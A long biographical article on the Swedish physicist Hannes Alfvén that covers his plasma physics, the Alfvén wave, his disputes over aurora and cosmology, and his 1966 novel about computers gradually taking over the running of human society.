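# Hannes Alfvén: plasma physicist, novelist and critic of nuclear technology

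## Who was Hannes Alfvén, and how did his career run?

Hannes Alfvén (1908–1995) was a Swedish physicist who worked out how electrically conducting fluids and magnetic fields move together. He shared the 1970 Nobel Prize in Physics for this theory, magnetohydrodynamics, which physicists now use to study the Sun, the space around the Earth and nuclear fusion experiments. He also wrote a novel, *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* (in English *The Tale of the Big Computer*), which the Swedish publisher Bonniers released in late 1966 under the pseudonym Olof Johannesson. It is a history of the world narrated by a computer, in which machines gradually take over running society from people. According to Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, an essay about an unfinished opera based on the same story, the book was an instant success and Alfvén was identified as its author within weeks. He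 was by then a scientific adviser to the Swedish government, and he later campaigned against nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

### Plasma and magnetohydrodynamics

A plasma is a gas hot or thin enough that many of its atoms have split into electrons and ions, which lets it conduct electricity. The American chemist Irving Langmuir introduced the word in 1928 without explaining the choice. In *Double Layers and Circuits in Astrophysics*, Alfvén (1986) guessed that it came from medicine. He also wrote that plasma makes up more than 99 per cent of the universe, at least by volume.

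A magnetic field has almost no effect on the motion of an ordinary gas, but it has a large effect on a plasma, because the plasma's motion and the field affect each other. When plasma moves at velocity v across a magnetic field B, an electric field v × B arises in it and can drive an electric current. This current, of density j, produces its own magnetic field, described by Maxwell's equation ∇ × B = μ₀j, where μ₀ is a constant. The total magnetic field then exerts a force j × B per unit volume on the plasma, at right angles to both the current and the field. This force changes the plasma's motion, which in turn changes the electric field.

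Magnetohydrodynamics (MHD), the theory of conducting fluids in magnetic fields, combines the equations of fluid flow with those of electromagnetism. Bonolis points out in *Prof. Dr. Hannes Olof Gösta Alfvén > Research Profile* that the two subjects were well established but separate until the early 1940s. The fluid can be a liquid or a gas, and Alfvén and his students checked many of his results on liquid mercury flowing in a strong magnetic field.

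Sunspots are dark patches on the Sun where the magnetic field is unusually strong. Alfvén reasoned that currents in the solar plasma must cause those fields, and that the fields and currents together must move the plasma. His work on the aurora, which begins when bursts of charged particles from the Sun run into the Earth's magnetic field, led him towards magnetohydrodynamics (MHD) from the late 1930s. Fusion researchers use the same physics. To join light nuclei, they need a plasma so hot that it would destroy the walls of any container it touched, so they use magnetic fields to hold it away from the walls.

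MHD has limits because it treats a plasma as one continuous fluid, not as separate particles. Alfvén spent much of his later career telling colleagues that they had forgotten these limits.

### From Norrköping to La Jolla

Alfvén grew up in Norrköping, in eastern Sweden, where both his parents practised medicine. His mother, Anna-Clara Romanus, was one of the country's first female physicians. He later traced his career to two things from his school years, a popular astronomy book by the French writer Camille Flammarion and the school's radio club. He built his own receiver, and although Norrköping was too far from Stockholm for Swedish broadcasts, he could pick up music from Aberdeen, according to *Hannes Olof Gösta Alfvén*, a biography on the history-of-mathematics website MacTutor.

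In 1926 he went to Uppsala University to study mathematics and physics. The department specialised in spectroscopy, the study of matter through the light it gives off or absorbs, but Alfvén preferred electronics and what would now be called nuclear physics. ETHW's *Hannes Alfvén*, an entry in an engineering-history wiki, treats this choice as an early sign of a contrarian streak. By his own account, his doctoral thesis on very short electromagnetic waves grew directly out of the radio club.

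The Nobel Foundation's *Hannes Alfvén* (1970), which dates from the time of the award, puts his doctorate in 1934. Two obituaries by Carl-Gunne Fälthammar, a close colleague, disagree about his age when he took the degree. The one MacTutor reproduces gives 24, and the one for the European Geosciences Union gives 26. If Alfvén was born on 30 May 1908, he was 25 or 26 in 1934. An age of 24 would fit ETHW's date of 1932 for the thesis, but nearly every other account gives 1934, which is the safer year. Fälthammar gives the birthday as 30 May in both obituaries but as 20 May in the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers' *Alfvén, Hannes Olof Gösta* (2007). The Californian university where Alfvén later worked also gave 30 May, so 20 May is probably a slip.

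While a graduate student, Alfvén published a theory of the origin of cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. He lectured at Uppsala after his doctorate. According to Pease (1995), in *Obituary*, he also had some training abroad, under Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge and Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner in Berlin. In 1937 he became a research physicist at the new Nobel Institute for Physics in Stockholm.

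The Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (KTH) appointed Alfvén professor of the theory of electricity in 1940. In 1945 it gave him a personal chair of electronics, which it renamed plasma physics in 1963. Under him, the department grew into plasma physics, fusion and accelerator technology, and Pease calls it "a Mecca" for the physics of space and of conducting gases.

In 1967, after a public quarrel over Swedish nuclear research, Alfvén took a second post at the University of California San Diego (UCSD). He joined a department that the radio physicist Henry Booker had begun to assemble the year before. From then on he spent autumn and winter in La Jolla, the seaside district where the university stands, and spring and summer in Stockholm. Fälthammar recalled that the Swedish stay ran from one equinox to the other. Alfvén was at his beach house in La Jolla when news of the Nobel Prize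 came, and Time (1970) reported that he went back to bed.

Accounts differ on Alfvén's title in California and on when the post ended. Fälthammar's encyclopedia entry lists him as a research physicist until 1973 and a professor from 1973 to 1975. UCSD's press release *Dr. Hannes Alfven honored for plasma physics, astrophysics achievements* (1972) lists him as a senior lecturer from 1967 to 1970 and then as professor in residence. The press release is the better evidence because his employer wrote it while he held the job.

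Sources disagree on when Alfvén's San Diego post ended. Fälthammar gives 1988 and Pease 1989, while AIP's *Hannes Alfvén*, a career table from the American Institute of Physics, and the plasma physicist Anthony Peratt's dictionary biography, *Alfvén, Hannes Olof Gosta* (2008), both give 1991. The dates differ partly because it is unclear what counts as the end. By Fälthammar's dates, Alfvén had retired from his KTH chair in 1973 and was professor emeritus in San Diego from 1975, so the change around 1990 was the end of his yearly moves between Stockholm and San Diego. In December 1988, UCSD (1988) still described him as dividing his time between the two cities. Peratt also describes him serving wine to guests in his La Jolla apartment at 82, which was mid-1990 at the earliest. Perhaps he moved home in 1988 or 1989 and kept visiting until about 1991. He died at Djursholm, outside Stockholm,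 on 2 April 1995.

### An engineer's route into astronomy

Alfvén studied mathematics and physics, and Uppsala appointed him lecturer in physics in the year of his doctorate, so the historian Patrick McCray's statement in *The Engineer as Work of Art* (2016) that he "originally trained as a power engineer" seems wrong, or at least loose. The label is understandable, though, because he held chairs in electrical subjects at a technical institute. Peratt also reports that Alfvén thought of himself as an electrical power engineer first and rather enjoyed it when cosmologists accused him of trespassing. When his book *Cosmical Electrodynamics* appeared in 1950, the British astrophysicist T. G. Cowling called him an "electrical engineer in Stockholm" in a review.

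The usual example of this background's influence is the double layer, a thin region in a plasma with positive charge concentrated on one side, negative charge on the other, and a strong electric field in between. Peratt presents the idea as Alfvén's own insight. In his account, Alfvén could see a substation on Sweden's high-voltage power lines from his laboratory window, where electrical discharges were breaking down the porcelain insulators. He proposed double layers while trying to solve this problem.

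Alfvén gave a different account in a 1986 lecture, one less flattering to himself. The trouble was in the rectifiers. Langmuir had already made the first detailed analyses of double layers in the 1920s, and Alfvén's colleague Nicolai Herlofson led the Stockholm experiments. Alfvén's account deserves more trust because he had no reason to play down his own part.

Sweden's water power is in the north and its industry is in the south, about 1,000 kilometres away. Direct current is cheaper to send that far, so engineers converted the supply with mercury rectifiers, tubes of mercury vapour that pass current in only one direction. The vapour had to be very thin to withstand the reverse voltage during one half of each cycle of the alternating current. But the tube had to carry a large current during the other half, and a thin plasma has few electrons to carry it.

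If the current density rose too far, the electrons drifted faster than their random thermal speed, the plasma became unstable and a double layer formed. Extra voltage then fell across the layer without increasing the current. Sometimes the layer exploded. Electrons accelerated in the layer struck the plasma on one side and pushed it away, while ions did the same on the other side. As the gap widened, the voltage across it rose, pushing the two sides apart even harder until the current stopped. A current I in a circuit of inductance L (a measure of how strongly the circuit resists changes in current) stores energy equal to ½LI² in its magnetic field. With hundreds of kilometres of line attached, the circuit released that energy at the break as enormous overvoltages, and sparks filled the rectifier station.

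The Stockholm group concluded that any circuit with inductance can explode when something interrupts its current. In 1964 two of its members, Jacobsen and Carlqvist, suggested that solar flares work the same way. Alfvén had proposed in 1958 that electric fields along the Earth's magnetic field lines, perhaps in double layers, speed up the electrons that cause the aurora.

Fälthammar writes that colleagues discarded the auroral proposal at first, until measurements in space revived it. An article from the American Physical Society (APS) describes a later, very direct observation: Mozer and colleagues recorded 7,000 double layers passing a spacecraft in one minute. Each was a step of about 30 volts. They travelled at 3,100 kilometres per second and typically lasted 0.45 milliseconds, so a typical layer was roughly 1.4 kilometres thick. These measurements confirm that double layers exist in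 space, but they don't show whether double layers drive solar flares.

Alfvén continued to model plasmas as electric circuits. In the 1986 lecture he drew the aurora, solar flares and pairs of radio sources far outside our galaxy as loops with a generator, an inductance and a double layer. He admitted that there are no metal wires in space, and when he asked whether the approach was useful as a first approximation, he answered "Maybe." He defended it by saying that a city map is useful because it does not try to show every house. Although he had founded MHD, he also told the audience that fluid models of a plasma are useless for energy transfer through double layers.

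Alfvén's study of the Sun's atmosphere also led him to invent the trochotron, a vacuum tube that uses an electron beam in crossed electric and magnetic fields. According to Fälthammar, Alfvén followed one principle throughout his work from 1933 on, that theories about space must agree with laboratory experiments because the same laws of nature apply everywhere.

### Alfvén as a teacher

Fälthammar writes in both obituaries that Alfvén shared ideas with his students and colleagues without asking for his name on the resulting papers. A friend's obituary is limited evidence of generosity, but the rectifier episode fits the description. Alfvén credited the experiments to Herlofson and cited the solar-flare suggestion as the work of Jacobsen and Carlqvist alone.

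One of Alfvén's more unusual students was Billy Klüver, who later worked as an engineer at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey and became known for bringing engineers together with artists such as Robert Rauschenberg. Klüver was also president of the Stockholm University Film Society, and according to Science Friday's *How a Bohemian Engineer Helped Blend Art and Science*, he persuaded Alfvén to accept an animated film as his thesis. The film, *Motion of Electrons in Electric and Magnetic Fields*, covered one of Alfvén's specialities and used hand-drawn cels, as Walt Disney did. Getty's *Experiments in Art and Technology* plays an excerpt in which a narrator describes an "electron cannon" firing a beam into the field and begins to calculate the energy.

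The film's date is uncertain. Science Friday says Klüver graduated in 1951, but Triple Canopy says he completed the film in 1954, so either he finished it after his degree or one of the years is wrong. Alfvén thanked him for the thesis project in a dedication in Klüver's copy of the computer novel.

### The biographers

Much of the published writing about Alfvén's life comes from people who worked with him or admired him. Fälthammar wrote the 1963 edition of *Cosmical Electrodynamics* with him, succeeded him at KTH, and ended one of the obituaries with thanks for his "deep personal friendship". Peratt, whose plasma simulations Alfvén praised in the 1986 lecture, begins by ranking him among the greatest intellects of the twentieth century.

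Later writers rely on these two. MacTutor's biography cites both, and Bonolis repeats some of Peratt's sentences almost word for word. Writers also repeat earlier praise. The space physicist Alexander Dessler wrote in 1970 of Alfvén's "massive contributions", and *Particle Beams and Basic Phenomena in the Plasma Universe* (1988), the editorial of a journal issue for his eightieth birthday, uses the same phrase. Half a dozen accounts that agree may therefore rest on only two or three independent sources. Alfvén's papers in San Diego fill thirty boxes but hold no extensive record of his personal life, according to UCSD's guide to them, *Hannes Alfvén Papers, 1945-1991*.

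The slant does little harm to the record of posts and dates, since the errors are small and other records can correct most of them. It matters more in the story that Alfvén was a genius whom his colleagues ignored. MacTutor attributes the controversy over his ideas "entirely" to their novelty, which it says most scientists failed to appreciate for years. Fälthammar's obituary of Alfvén is more careful, and also lists ideas that physicists had still not accepted when Alfvén died, including a universe made of equal parts matter and antimatter.

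## What did he discover, and why did other physicists resist it?

Alfvén's best-known discovery is a wave that travels along magnetic field lines in a conducting fluid. He announced it on 3 October 1942 in a single-column letter to *Nature*, *Existence of Electromagnetic-Hydrodynamic Waves*. He argued that the wave follows from the way a conducting liquid and a magnetic field affect each other. As far as he knew, nobody had noticed it before.

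### The Alfvén wave

A perfectly conducting, incompressible fluid of density ρ starts at rest in a uniform magnetic field B₀ along the z direction. If the fluid gains a small sideways velocity v that varies along z, its motion bends the field lines, which adds a small sideways field b to B₀.

Where the field lines bend, b changes along z, and Maxwell's equation then requires a current of density (1/μ₀) ∂b/∂z. The main field B₀ pushes this current sideways, and the fluid accelerates:

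ρ ∂v/∂t = (B₀/μ₀) ∂b/∂z

The field lines also move with the fluid, because it conducts perfectly (the frozen-in field). If the fluid at one point on a line moves sideways faster than the fluid at the next point, the line tilts more and b grows:

∂b/∂t = B₀ ∂v/∂z

Differentiating the force equation with respect to time and substituting the field equation gives

∂²v/∂t² = (B₀²/μ₀ρ) ∂²v/∂z²

This is the standard wave equation, with speed B₀/√(μ₀ρ), which physicists call the Alfvén speed. A wave on a stretched string obeys the same equation, and its speed is the square root of the ratio of the string's tension to its mass per unit length. Here B₀²/μ₀ replaces the tension and ρ replaces the mass per unit length, so the wave travels faster in a stronger field and slower in a denser fluid.

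The solar wind, the stream of plasma that flows out from the Sun, typically has a magnetic field of 5 nanotesla near the Earth and contains 5 protons per cubic centimetre, or about 8.4 × 10⁻²¹ kilograms per cubic metre. For these values, the formula gives a wave speed of 49 kilometres per second. Liquid mercury is so much denser that even in a field of one tesla the speed is only 7.7 metres per second.

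Russell (2018), in *75th Anniversary of 'Existence of Electromagnetic-Hydrodynamic Waves'*, notes that lecturers still teach Alfvén's original model unchanged, down to the field in the z direction. The mathematics is short and hard to dispute if one accepts the assumptions.

### Disbelief, and Fermi's "of course"

The wave seemed impossible because physicists believed that electromagnetic waves could enter a conductor only to a short depth. KTH's *Researchers follow Hannes Alfvén's path of discovery* explains that better conductors have shorter depths. In a perfect conductor, the depth would be zero. But this argument assumes that the conductor stays still, and Alfvén's wave depends on the motion of the conducting fluid.

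In "Memoirs of a Dissident Scientist", a 1988 essay in *American Scientist*, Alfvén recalled that hardly anyone believed in the waves for six years. The astrophysicists Lyman Spitzer and Martin Schwarzschild were the main exceptions. Colleagues wrote to him that the idea was nonsense, arguing that James Clerk Maxwell, who founded the theory of electromagnetic waves, would have described such waves if they existed.

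According to the same essay, opinion changed in 1948, when Alfvén gave a seminar on cosmic rays in Chicago and the Nobel laureate Enrico Fermi asked him about the waves. Fermi listened for five or ten minutes and said, "Of course such waves could exist." According to Alfvén, every physicist was saying "of course" by the next day.

Many accounts repeat this story, but Alfvén is probably the source for all of them. Fälthammar's obituary for the European Geosciences Union attributes it to him, and Peratt's *Alfvén, Hannes Olof Gosta* gives Dessler's version but cites the 1988 essay. Russell therefore checked the story against publications of the time. Alfvén's circle in Stockholm did produce nearly all the progress on the waves in the 1940s, and Fermi's 1949 paper on cosmic rays was a rare contribution from abroad. International interest then grew quickly.

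Physicists accepted the waves partly because of Fermi's reputation, but also because his paper explained them clearly and applied them to a famous problem, the origin of cosmic rays. Dismissing the waves as "nonsense" had probably been common before then, but not universal. Cowling attacked Alfvén's theory of sunspots in 1946, but Russell finds that the same paper shows Cowling clearly understood and appreciated the waves.

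In 1949 Stig Lundquist, one of the Stockholm group, produced the waves in liquid mercury, at roughly the speed the formula predicts. Other groups later produced them in ionised helium and liquid sodium. Evidence from space came in the 1960s. Paul Coleman analysed measurements from Mariner 2, which NASA had launched towards Venus in 1962, and John Belcher and Leverett Davis analysed those from Mariner 5. They found that the solar wind is full of Alfvén waves, mostly travelling away from the Sun.

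### Sunspots and the hot corona

Alfvén had worked out the waves to explain sunspots, but his explanation was wrong. Stenflo (2015) describes the theory in *History of Solar Magnetic Fields since George Ellery Hale*. In this theory, the Sun had a magnetic field left over from its formation, which ran through its core. Physicists at the time thought the core, at about 25 million degrees, was hot enough to churn like boiling water. Alfvén proposed that disturbances there travelled outwards along the field as waves and appeared at the surface as sunspots.

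Jan Stenflo, whom Alfvén mentored, calls this "an incorrect theory worthy of a Nobel Prize". The main evidence against it came from the American astronomer Horace Babcock, who found that the Sun's general magnetic field reverses every 11 years. A field fixed in the core since the Sun's birth could not do that. Alfvén suspected that Babcock's instrument gave a false reading because it averaged over magnetic spots too small for it to separate. In 1965 he sent Stenflo, then 22, to an observatory in Crimea to show this, but Stenflo's measurements helped confirm Babcock's result.

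The waves proved more useful for explaining the heat of the corona, the Sun's thin outer atmosphere. In 1941 the Swedish physicist Bengt Edlén showed that the corona is hotter than a million degrees, although the surface below is only a few thousand. Alfvén suggested in 1947 that granules, the cells of hot gas that rise and sink at the surface, shake the field lines and send waves upwards, and that electrical resistance in the corona turns the waves' energy into heat. Cowling pointed out in 1953 that the formula Alfvén used for resistance made the heating far too large, and the physicist Jack Piddington confirmed this with detailed calculations. Other physicists kept the idea of waves from the granules and looked for a different way to turn them into heat.

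The search for Alfvén's waves continues. In a plasma of uneven density, a pure Alfvén wave twists the plasma back and forth around the field line without moving the whole structure sideways, so ordinary images do not show it. AURA's *Scientists Spot Long-Hypothesized Twisting Magnetic Waves in the Sun’s Corona* (2025), from the consortium that runs the US solar observatory, reports the first evidence of such waves in the corona. Richard Morton's team used the Inouye Solar Telescope in Hawaii to measure small shifts in the wavelength of light from hot iron, which show plasma moving towards or away from the telescope. The twisting motions were only about 0.25 kilometres per second, according to *Synthetic Fe XIII 1074.7 nm Observations of Torsional Alfvén Waves* (2026). They may still carry as much energy as the better-known waves that sway whole structures from side to side.

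In *A magneto-convective origin for solar-wind Alfvénic fluctuations* (November 2026), Morton, Huang and colleagues tested whether churning at the Sun's surface also produces the waves in the solar wind. The lower atmosphere should reflect slow oscillations and damp fast ones, leaving mostly waves that repeat every few minutes. They found this pattern in the corona and in 270 two-hour stretches of solar-wind data from the Parker Solar Probe, which flies very close to the Sun. In both places the energy peaked at about one oscillation every three minutes.

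The main rival explanation is reconnection, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin, throwing out jets of plasma. Morton and colleagues estimate that such jets disturb any given field line less than 0.1 per cent of the time, too rarely to sustain waves that are almost always present. They conclude that surface motions supply a steady flow of energy to the wind and that reconnection adds bursts. They compared averages and did not follow waves along a single field line from the Sun to the probe. In his 1947 paper on the corona, Alfvén made a similar division, attributing the "normal" heating to waves from granules and some extra heating to electrical discharges.

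Nobody has fully worked out how the waves heat the corona. *A self-consistent solar coronal heating model by Alfvénic waves* (2026) describes a simulation in which the waves heat it, but neighbouring plasma in the simulation moves in step over distances five to ten times shorter than in the real corona.

### Chapman and the aurora

At the start of the twentieth century, the Norwegian physicist Kristian Birkeland proposed that electric currents flow from space down the Earth's magnetic field lines into the upper atmosphere and cause the aurora. After Birkeland died in 1917, the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman became the leading authority on the subject. Chapman held that the currents flow only within the ionosphere, the electrically conducting layer of the upper atmosphere. As Bonolis explains, Chapman argued that currents could not cross the vacuum of space. His theory also had neat equations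 that any student could use.

Alfvén took Birkeland's side. In a 1939 paper on magnetic storms and the aurora, he argued that streams of particles from the Sun carry magnetic fields, which spacecraft confirmed decades later. He also found an easier way to calculate how charged particles move in a magnetic field. Each particle circles rapidly around a field line while the centre of the circle drifts slowly. Alfvén averaged out the circling and followed only the centre, a method that plasma physicists still use.

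According to Peratt, the American journal *Terrestrial Magnetism and Atmospheric Electricity* refused the paper because it disagreed with the calculations of Chapman and his colleagues. Alfvén published it through the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, where few physicists abroad would see it. Fälthammar and Gubbins (2007), in *Alfvén, Hannes*, list a partial reprint by the American Geophysical Union in 1970, 31 years later.

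Chapman's view was more reasonable than it may look now. Until the 1960s the evidence came mainly from magnetometers on the ground, and physicists could not use it to tell the two theories apart because some arrangements of Birkeland currents have almost no magnetic effect at ground level. To do that, they had to measure the magnetic field above the ionosphere.

Sources date the confirmation to either 1967 or 1974 because two satellites contributed different evidence. In 1963 the US Navy launched a satellite into a polar orbit at 1,100 kilometres. Its simple magnetometer was meant only to determine the satellite's orientation, but Alfred Zmuda and colleagues noticed sideways magnetic disturbances in its readings near the poles. In 1967 W. D. Cummings and Dessler attributed these to Birkeland currents. But the magnetometer measured the field along only one axis, and nobody knew the satellite's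 exact orientation for nearly every pass, so the readings did not show which way the currents flowed.

Zmuda and James Armstrong then put a magnetometer on another Navy satellite, Triad, that measured the field in all three directions. According to NASA, when Triad crossed a sheet of current, the field usually turned abruptly but its strength hardly changed. A current along the main field should have this effect, because it adds a small field at right angles to a much larger one. If the main field is 40,000 nanotesla, a sideways field of 500 nanotesla turns it by 0.7 degrees but strengthens it by only about 3 nanotesla. By 1974 Zmuda and Armstrong had used the data to map where the currents flow. Peratt's date of 1974 is therefore right for the detailed measurements, but most physicists in the field already had good reason to believe in the currents by 1967.

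Alfvén later wrote that Chapman's theories had held the subject back by decades. Dessler's 1970 account gives this some support. When he entered space physics in 1956, he went along with the common belief that electric fields could not exist in the plasma of space. He read Alfvén's work properly only after the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar shamed him into it, and he was shocked to find that Alfvén was right.

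But Chapman's mathematics was useful elsewhere. In 1957 he calculated that the hot corona should extend beyond the Earth's orbit. The following year the American physicist Eugene Parker built on this to predict the solar wind, where the Mariner spacecraft later found Alfvén's waves.

### The Nobel Prize and lecture

The other half of Alfvén's 1970 Nobel Prize went to the French physicist Louis Néel for discoveries about magnetism in solids.

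In his Nobel lecture, *Plasma physics, space research and the origin of the solar system* (1970), Alfvén spent more time on how the planets formed than on MHD, and much of what he said about plasma theory was critical. He argued that early fusion researchers had relied on elegant theories borrowed from the study of ordinary gases and had ignored the messy results of experiments with electrical discharges. This led to a crisis around 1960, when their plasmas did not behave as the theories predicted. He expected astrophysics to go through the same crisis. He said that many of its theorists had never seen a plasma in a laboratory, and that the plasma "absolutely refuses to obey" their theories, however beautiful they were.

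Alfvén was especially critical of the frozen-in field, although he had introduced the idea himself. In a perfect conductor there can be no electric field along a magnetic field line, so the line and the plasma move together. A double layer has a strong electric field along the line, which lets the plasma on one side slip relative to the plasma on the other. The frozen-in picture then fails, and he called it "often completely misleading".

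Alfvén's own wave model assumes a uniform field and a perfect conductor, both of which he listed among the faults of the elegant approach. He also overstated his case when he said that the elegant theories had very little to do with reality wherever spacecraft had been able to check them. A year earlier, Belcher and Davis had reported Alfvén waves in the measurements from Mariner 5. The simple model works well for waves in the solar wind but fails for phenomena such as the acceleration of electrons above the aurora.

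Russell wonders whether Alfvén was retaliating against Chapman's followers or was just being sceptical, as usual. Alfvén often argued against his own ideas once others became enthusiastic about them. Russell adds that MHD researchers have since taken up several of Alfvén's complaints, including the need to study unevenly structured plasmas, though fewer have followed his advice on currents and double layers.

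### What else he got right and wrong

In 1937 Alfvén proposed that the whole galaxy has a magnetic field. He had noticed that cosmic rays contain about as much energy per unit of volume as starlight does. If they escaped from the galaxy as quickly as light, their sources would have to be as powerful as all the stars together. A magnetic field would bend the rays' paths and keep them in the galaxy much longer, so weaker sources would be enough. Most physicists dismissed the idea because they thought the space between the stars was too empty to carry the necessary currents.

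Two later findings proved Alfvén right about the galaxy's magnetic field, according to the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers. Dust between the stars polarises starlight, which shows that a magnetic field lines up the grains. The galaxy also gives off radio waves of the kind that fast electrons produce as they spiral in a magnetic field. Astronomers accepted the field but apparently forgot that Alfvén had proposed it.

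He was also right about the critical ionisation velocity. Alfvén proposed that neutral gas moving through a magnetised plasma suddenly ionises and slows down once the kinetic energy of each atom, ½mv², reaches the energy needed to remove an electron. For hydrogen this happens at about 51 kilometres per second. The idea contradicted the plasma physics of the time, but experimenters later confirmed it in the laboratory and in space, according to the obituary on MacTutor. Alfvén had introduced it as part of a theory of how the planets formed. Peratt goes further and calls it the main mechanism of planet formation, which the experiments do not show.

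Alfvén's first theory of cosmic rays was better than the one he later defended. He first thought that they came from across the galaxy, which was why he had proposed the galactic field. Then the physicist Edward Teller persuaded him that they came from the Sun's neighbourhood. Teller later changed his mind, but Alfvén did not, as Corliss (1988) recounts in *Memoirs Of A Dissident Scientist*, a summary of Alfvén's essay. *American Scientist* printed the essay with a warning that almost all working astrophysicists rejected its theory. In 2012, after Alfvén's death, the spacecraft Voyager 1 left the region that the solar wind fills and detected more cosmic rays outside it than inside. If most of them came from near the Sun, there should have been fewer outside.

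Alfvén complained in the essay that the scientific establishment would not discuss such questions seriously with dissidents, and he rejected "all knowledgeable people agree" as an argument. He had some reason to feel shut out. His student Göran Marklund told KTH that in the early 1980s he asked Alfvén to co-author his first paper, but Alfvén refused because with his name on it the paper would have no chance of publication. But Alfvén had also, in Marklund's words, "essentially declared war" on some opponents.

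### Antimatter and the Big Bang

Alfvén disagreed most with other scientists about the universe as a whole. Building on an idea of the Swedish physicist Oskar Klein, he argued that the universe contains equal amounts of matter and antimatter. Matter and antimatter destroy each other and give off gamma rays when they meet, so something would have to keep them apart. Alfvén proposed that thin layers of hot plasma at the boundaries let so few particles through that the gamma rays would be too faint to detect.

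Gamma-ray observations make this very unlikely. Hot gas fills the space between the galaxies in a cluster, and if it were a mixture of matter and antimatter it would glow brightly in gamma rays. Astronomers see no such glow, so each cluster must consist almost entirely of one or the other. In 1998 the physicists Andrew Cohen, Alvaro De Rújula and Sheldon Glashow calculated that even if the regions of matter and antimatter were larger than clusters, their boundaries would produce more gamma rays than astronomers observe, unless our own region takes up nearly the whole visible universe. Their calculation assumes the Big Bang, which Alfvén could have rejected, but the argument from clusters does not depend on that assumption.

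He also rejected the Big Bang and thought the universe had always existed. He said the theory's appeal was "more ideological than scientific" and pointed out that one of its founders, Georges Lemaître, was a Catholic priest. This argument about motives did not address the physical evidence. A faint microwave glow fills the whole sky, and in 1990 NASA's COBE satellite showed that its spectrum almost perfectly matches that of a body at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A universe that was once hot and dense would leave this kind of radiation behind, whereas a mixture of sources at different distances and temperatures would not easily produce it. The Big Bang also explains why about a quarter of ordinary matter is helium, far more than stars could have made. In an infinitely old universe, stars should have used up their hydrogen long ago, unless something keeps replacing it.

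Alfvén's better objection was that such a smooth beginning could not have led to today's clumpy universe. Peratt, who worked on the alternative theory, repeats this and says that the largest groups of galaxies are hard, if not impossible, to reconcile with the Big Bang. But the early universe was not perfectly smooth. In 1992 the COBE team announced that the microwave glow varies from place to place by about one part in 100,000. Simulations show that gravity, helped by unseen dark matter, can turn differences that small into galaxies and long filaments of galaxies like those astronomers observe.

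## How did he come to write a novel about computers, and what does it say?

*The Tale of the Big Computer* began as a bedtime story. Alfvén's daughter Inger had a five-year-old son, Gabriel, who had grown bored with Winnie-the-Pooh, and she asked her father to write the boy a new story. According to Nordic Women's Literature's *Inger Alfvén*, her own first novel came out in 1964, the year she qualified as a social worker.

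According to Triple Canopy, Alfvén's first draft was useless. Two male engineers and a woman with red lips and no stated profession discussed the future of society in flat, scientific dialogue. His daughter Inger told him that the subject suited adults better than children and that he should rethink the format. He agreed. He remembered an old, unsuccessful German novel that looked back on events from the future, and he borrowed its structure. This let him write the book as a history, without the characters and dialogue that were the worst parts of the draft, and he finished it in a few summer months.

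The pseudonym Olof Johannesson amounts to "Olof, son of Johannes". Olof was one of Alfvén's middle names, and Johannes was his father's name. Alfvén had read George Orwell and Aldous Huxley, and he disliked the way such writers moved between science and invention without making clear which was which. The pen name kept his own invention apart from his science. He had a practical reason to separate them in 1966. SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof* lists a popular book on antimatter and cosmology that he published under his real name that year.

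Alfvén's pseudonym hid his identity for only a few weeks. One critic joked that anyone with such wide knowledge and faultless logic must have come out of a computer laboratory. According to rumour, the publisher leaked Alfvén's name to get the book talked about.

### How the computers take over

The novel's narrator is a historian in the distant future, who begins with the formation of the Earth. According to the mystics and poets of the narrator's time, nature first tried to make computers directly, by concentrating the right minerals in the rocks. Geology could not produce anything so complicated, so nature made living things as an intermediate step. In this account, nerves were a first attempt at wires, and mammals outlasted the dinosaurs because their nervous systems worked faster. Humans were great because they alone could "perceive that the purpose of evolution was the computer".

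The narrator admits that a strict historian should avoid this talk of purpose. Alfvén makes computers the goal of evolution to make fun of people who treat humanity as the goal.

Alfvén tells the invention of the computer as a nativity story. It takes place in what may have been a converted stable, with "wise men" present, and the calendar starts from the machine's first signals. A rival machine from six months earlier counts only as the computer's "predecessor". Schlock Value's *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)* (2013), a reader's review of the American paperback, finds this parallel out of place. It is at least carefully worked out, since in Luke's gospel John the Baptist, the forerunner, is conceived six months before Jesus.

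The serious argument starts with what the narrator calls the Sociological Complexity Theorem. Before computers, meteorologists could write down the equations for the weather three days ahead, but solving them took longer than three days. Governments had the same problem. By the time they had studied society, chosen a measure and carried it out, new inventions had changed the conditions it was meant to address. The narrator puts the usual delay at ten years, five for a government to notice a change and five to act. Many brains working together might have been fast enough in principle, but people exchange information too slowly by speech and writing. The narrator concludes that humans could never have organised a stable society by themselves.

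The narrator praises the proof of this theorem but never gives it. The weather comparison shows only that central planning fails when the planners are slower than events. It leaves open whether people could keep a society stable in other ways, such as through many small local adjustments. Computers also make the problem worse, since they speed up the changes that people have to understand.

Alfvén's clearest example of this is a company. A computer works out the profit from each of three plans, and the manager chooses the largest figure. The calculation is too complex for him to check. Since the computer can also pick the largest of three numbers, he lets it decide while he is on holiday, and then more often. Soon other firms' purchasing computers will deal only with a sales computer. Eventually the computers draw up the plans as well, and the managers have only business trips and lunches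 left to do.

Three inventions tie everyone else to the network:

- The Teletotal combines telephone, radio and three-dimensional television. People use it to work, shop and attend meetings from home, and the big cities empty.
- The Minitotal is a version worn on the wrist. The law makes it compulsory, an alarm sounds if anyone takes it off, and the police use it to find out who was at the scene of a crime.
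- The Neurototal is an implant the size of a pea that connects a person's nerves to the network through the Minitotal. It is still spreading when the system collapses.

Politicians lose power the same way managers do. A government approves a new administrative computer without understanding the wiring diagram, and discovers too late "that it had abolished itself". In the "Complete Freedom Democracy" that follows, every citizen is a member of parliament. Before each vote, the computers list the proposals with the best one first. Most people find the proposals too hard to judge, so they fit their Teletotals with an "automatic voter" that always says yes to Proposal No. 1, though anyone may switch it off without penalty.

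### The Great Disaster and after

One day the Teletotals go silent all over the world, and then the lights go out. Food, water and heating depend on the computer network, and nobody can survey the damage without it. Most of the population dies of hunger and privation within a year. Survivors raid museums for axes, which few of them know how to use, and people who gardened, fished or hunted as a hobby have the best chance of living. The lakes clear and wild animals multiply.

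The narrator gives several explanations and admits that nobody has proved any of them. Two are technical. A central computer may have sent a faulty signal that cut off its own power, and so could not send a correction. Or the central computers, while dealing with a small fault, may have borrowed the machines that controlled the electricity supply.

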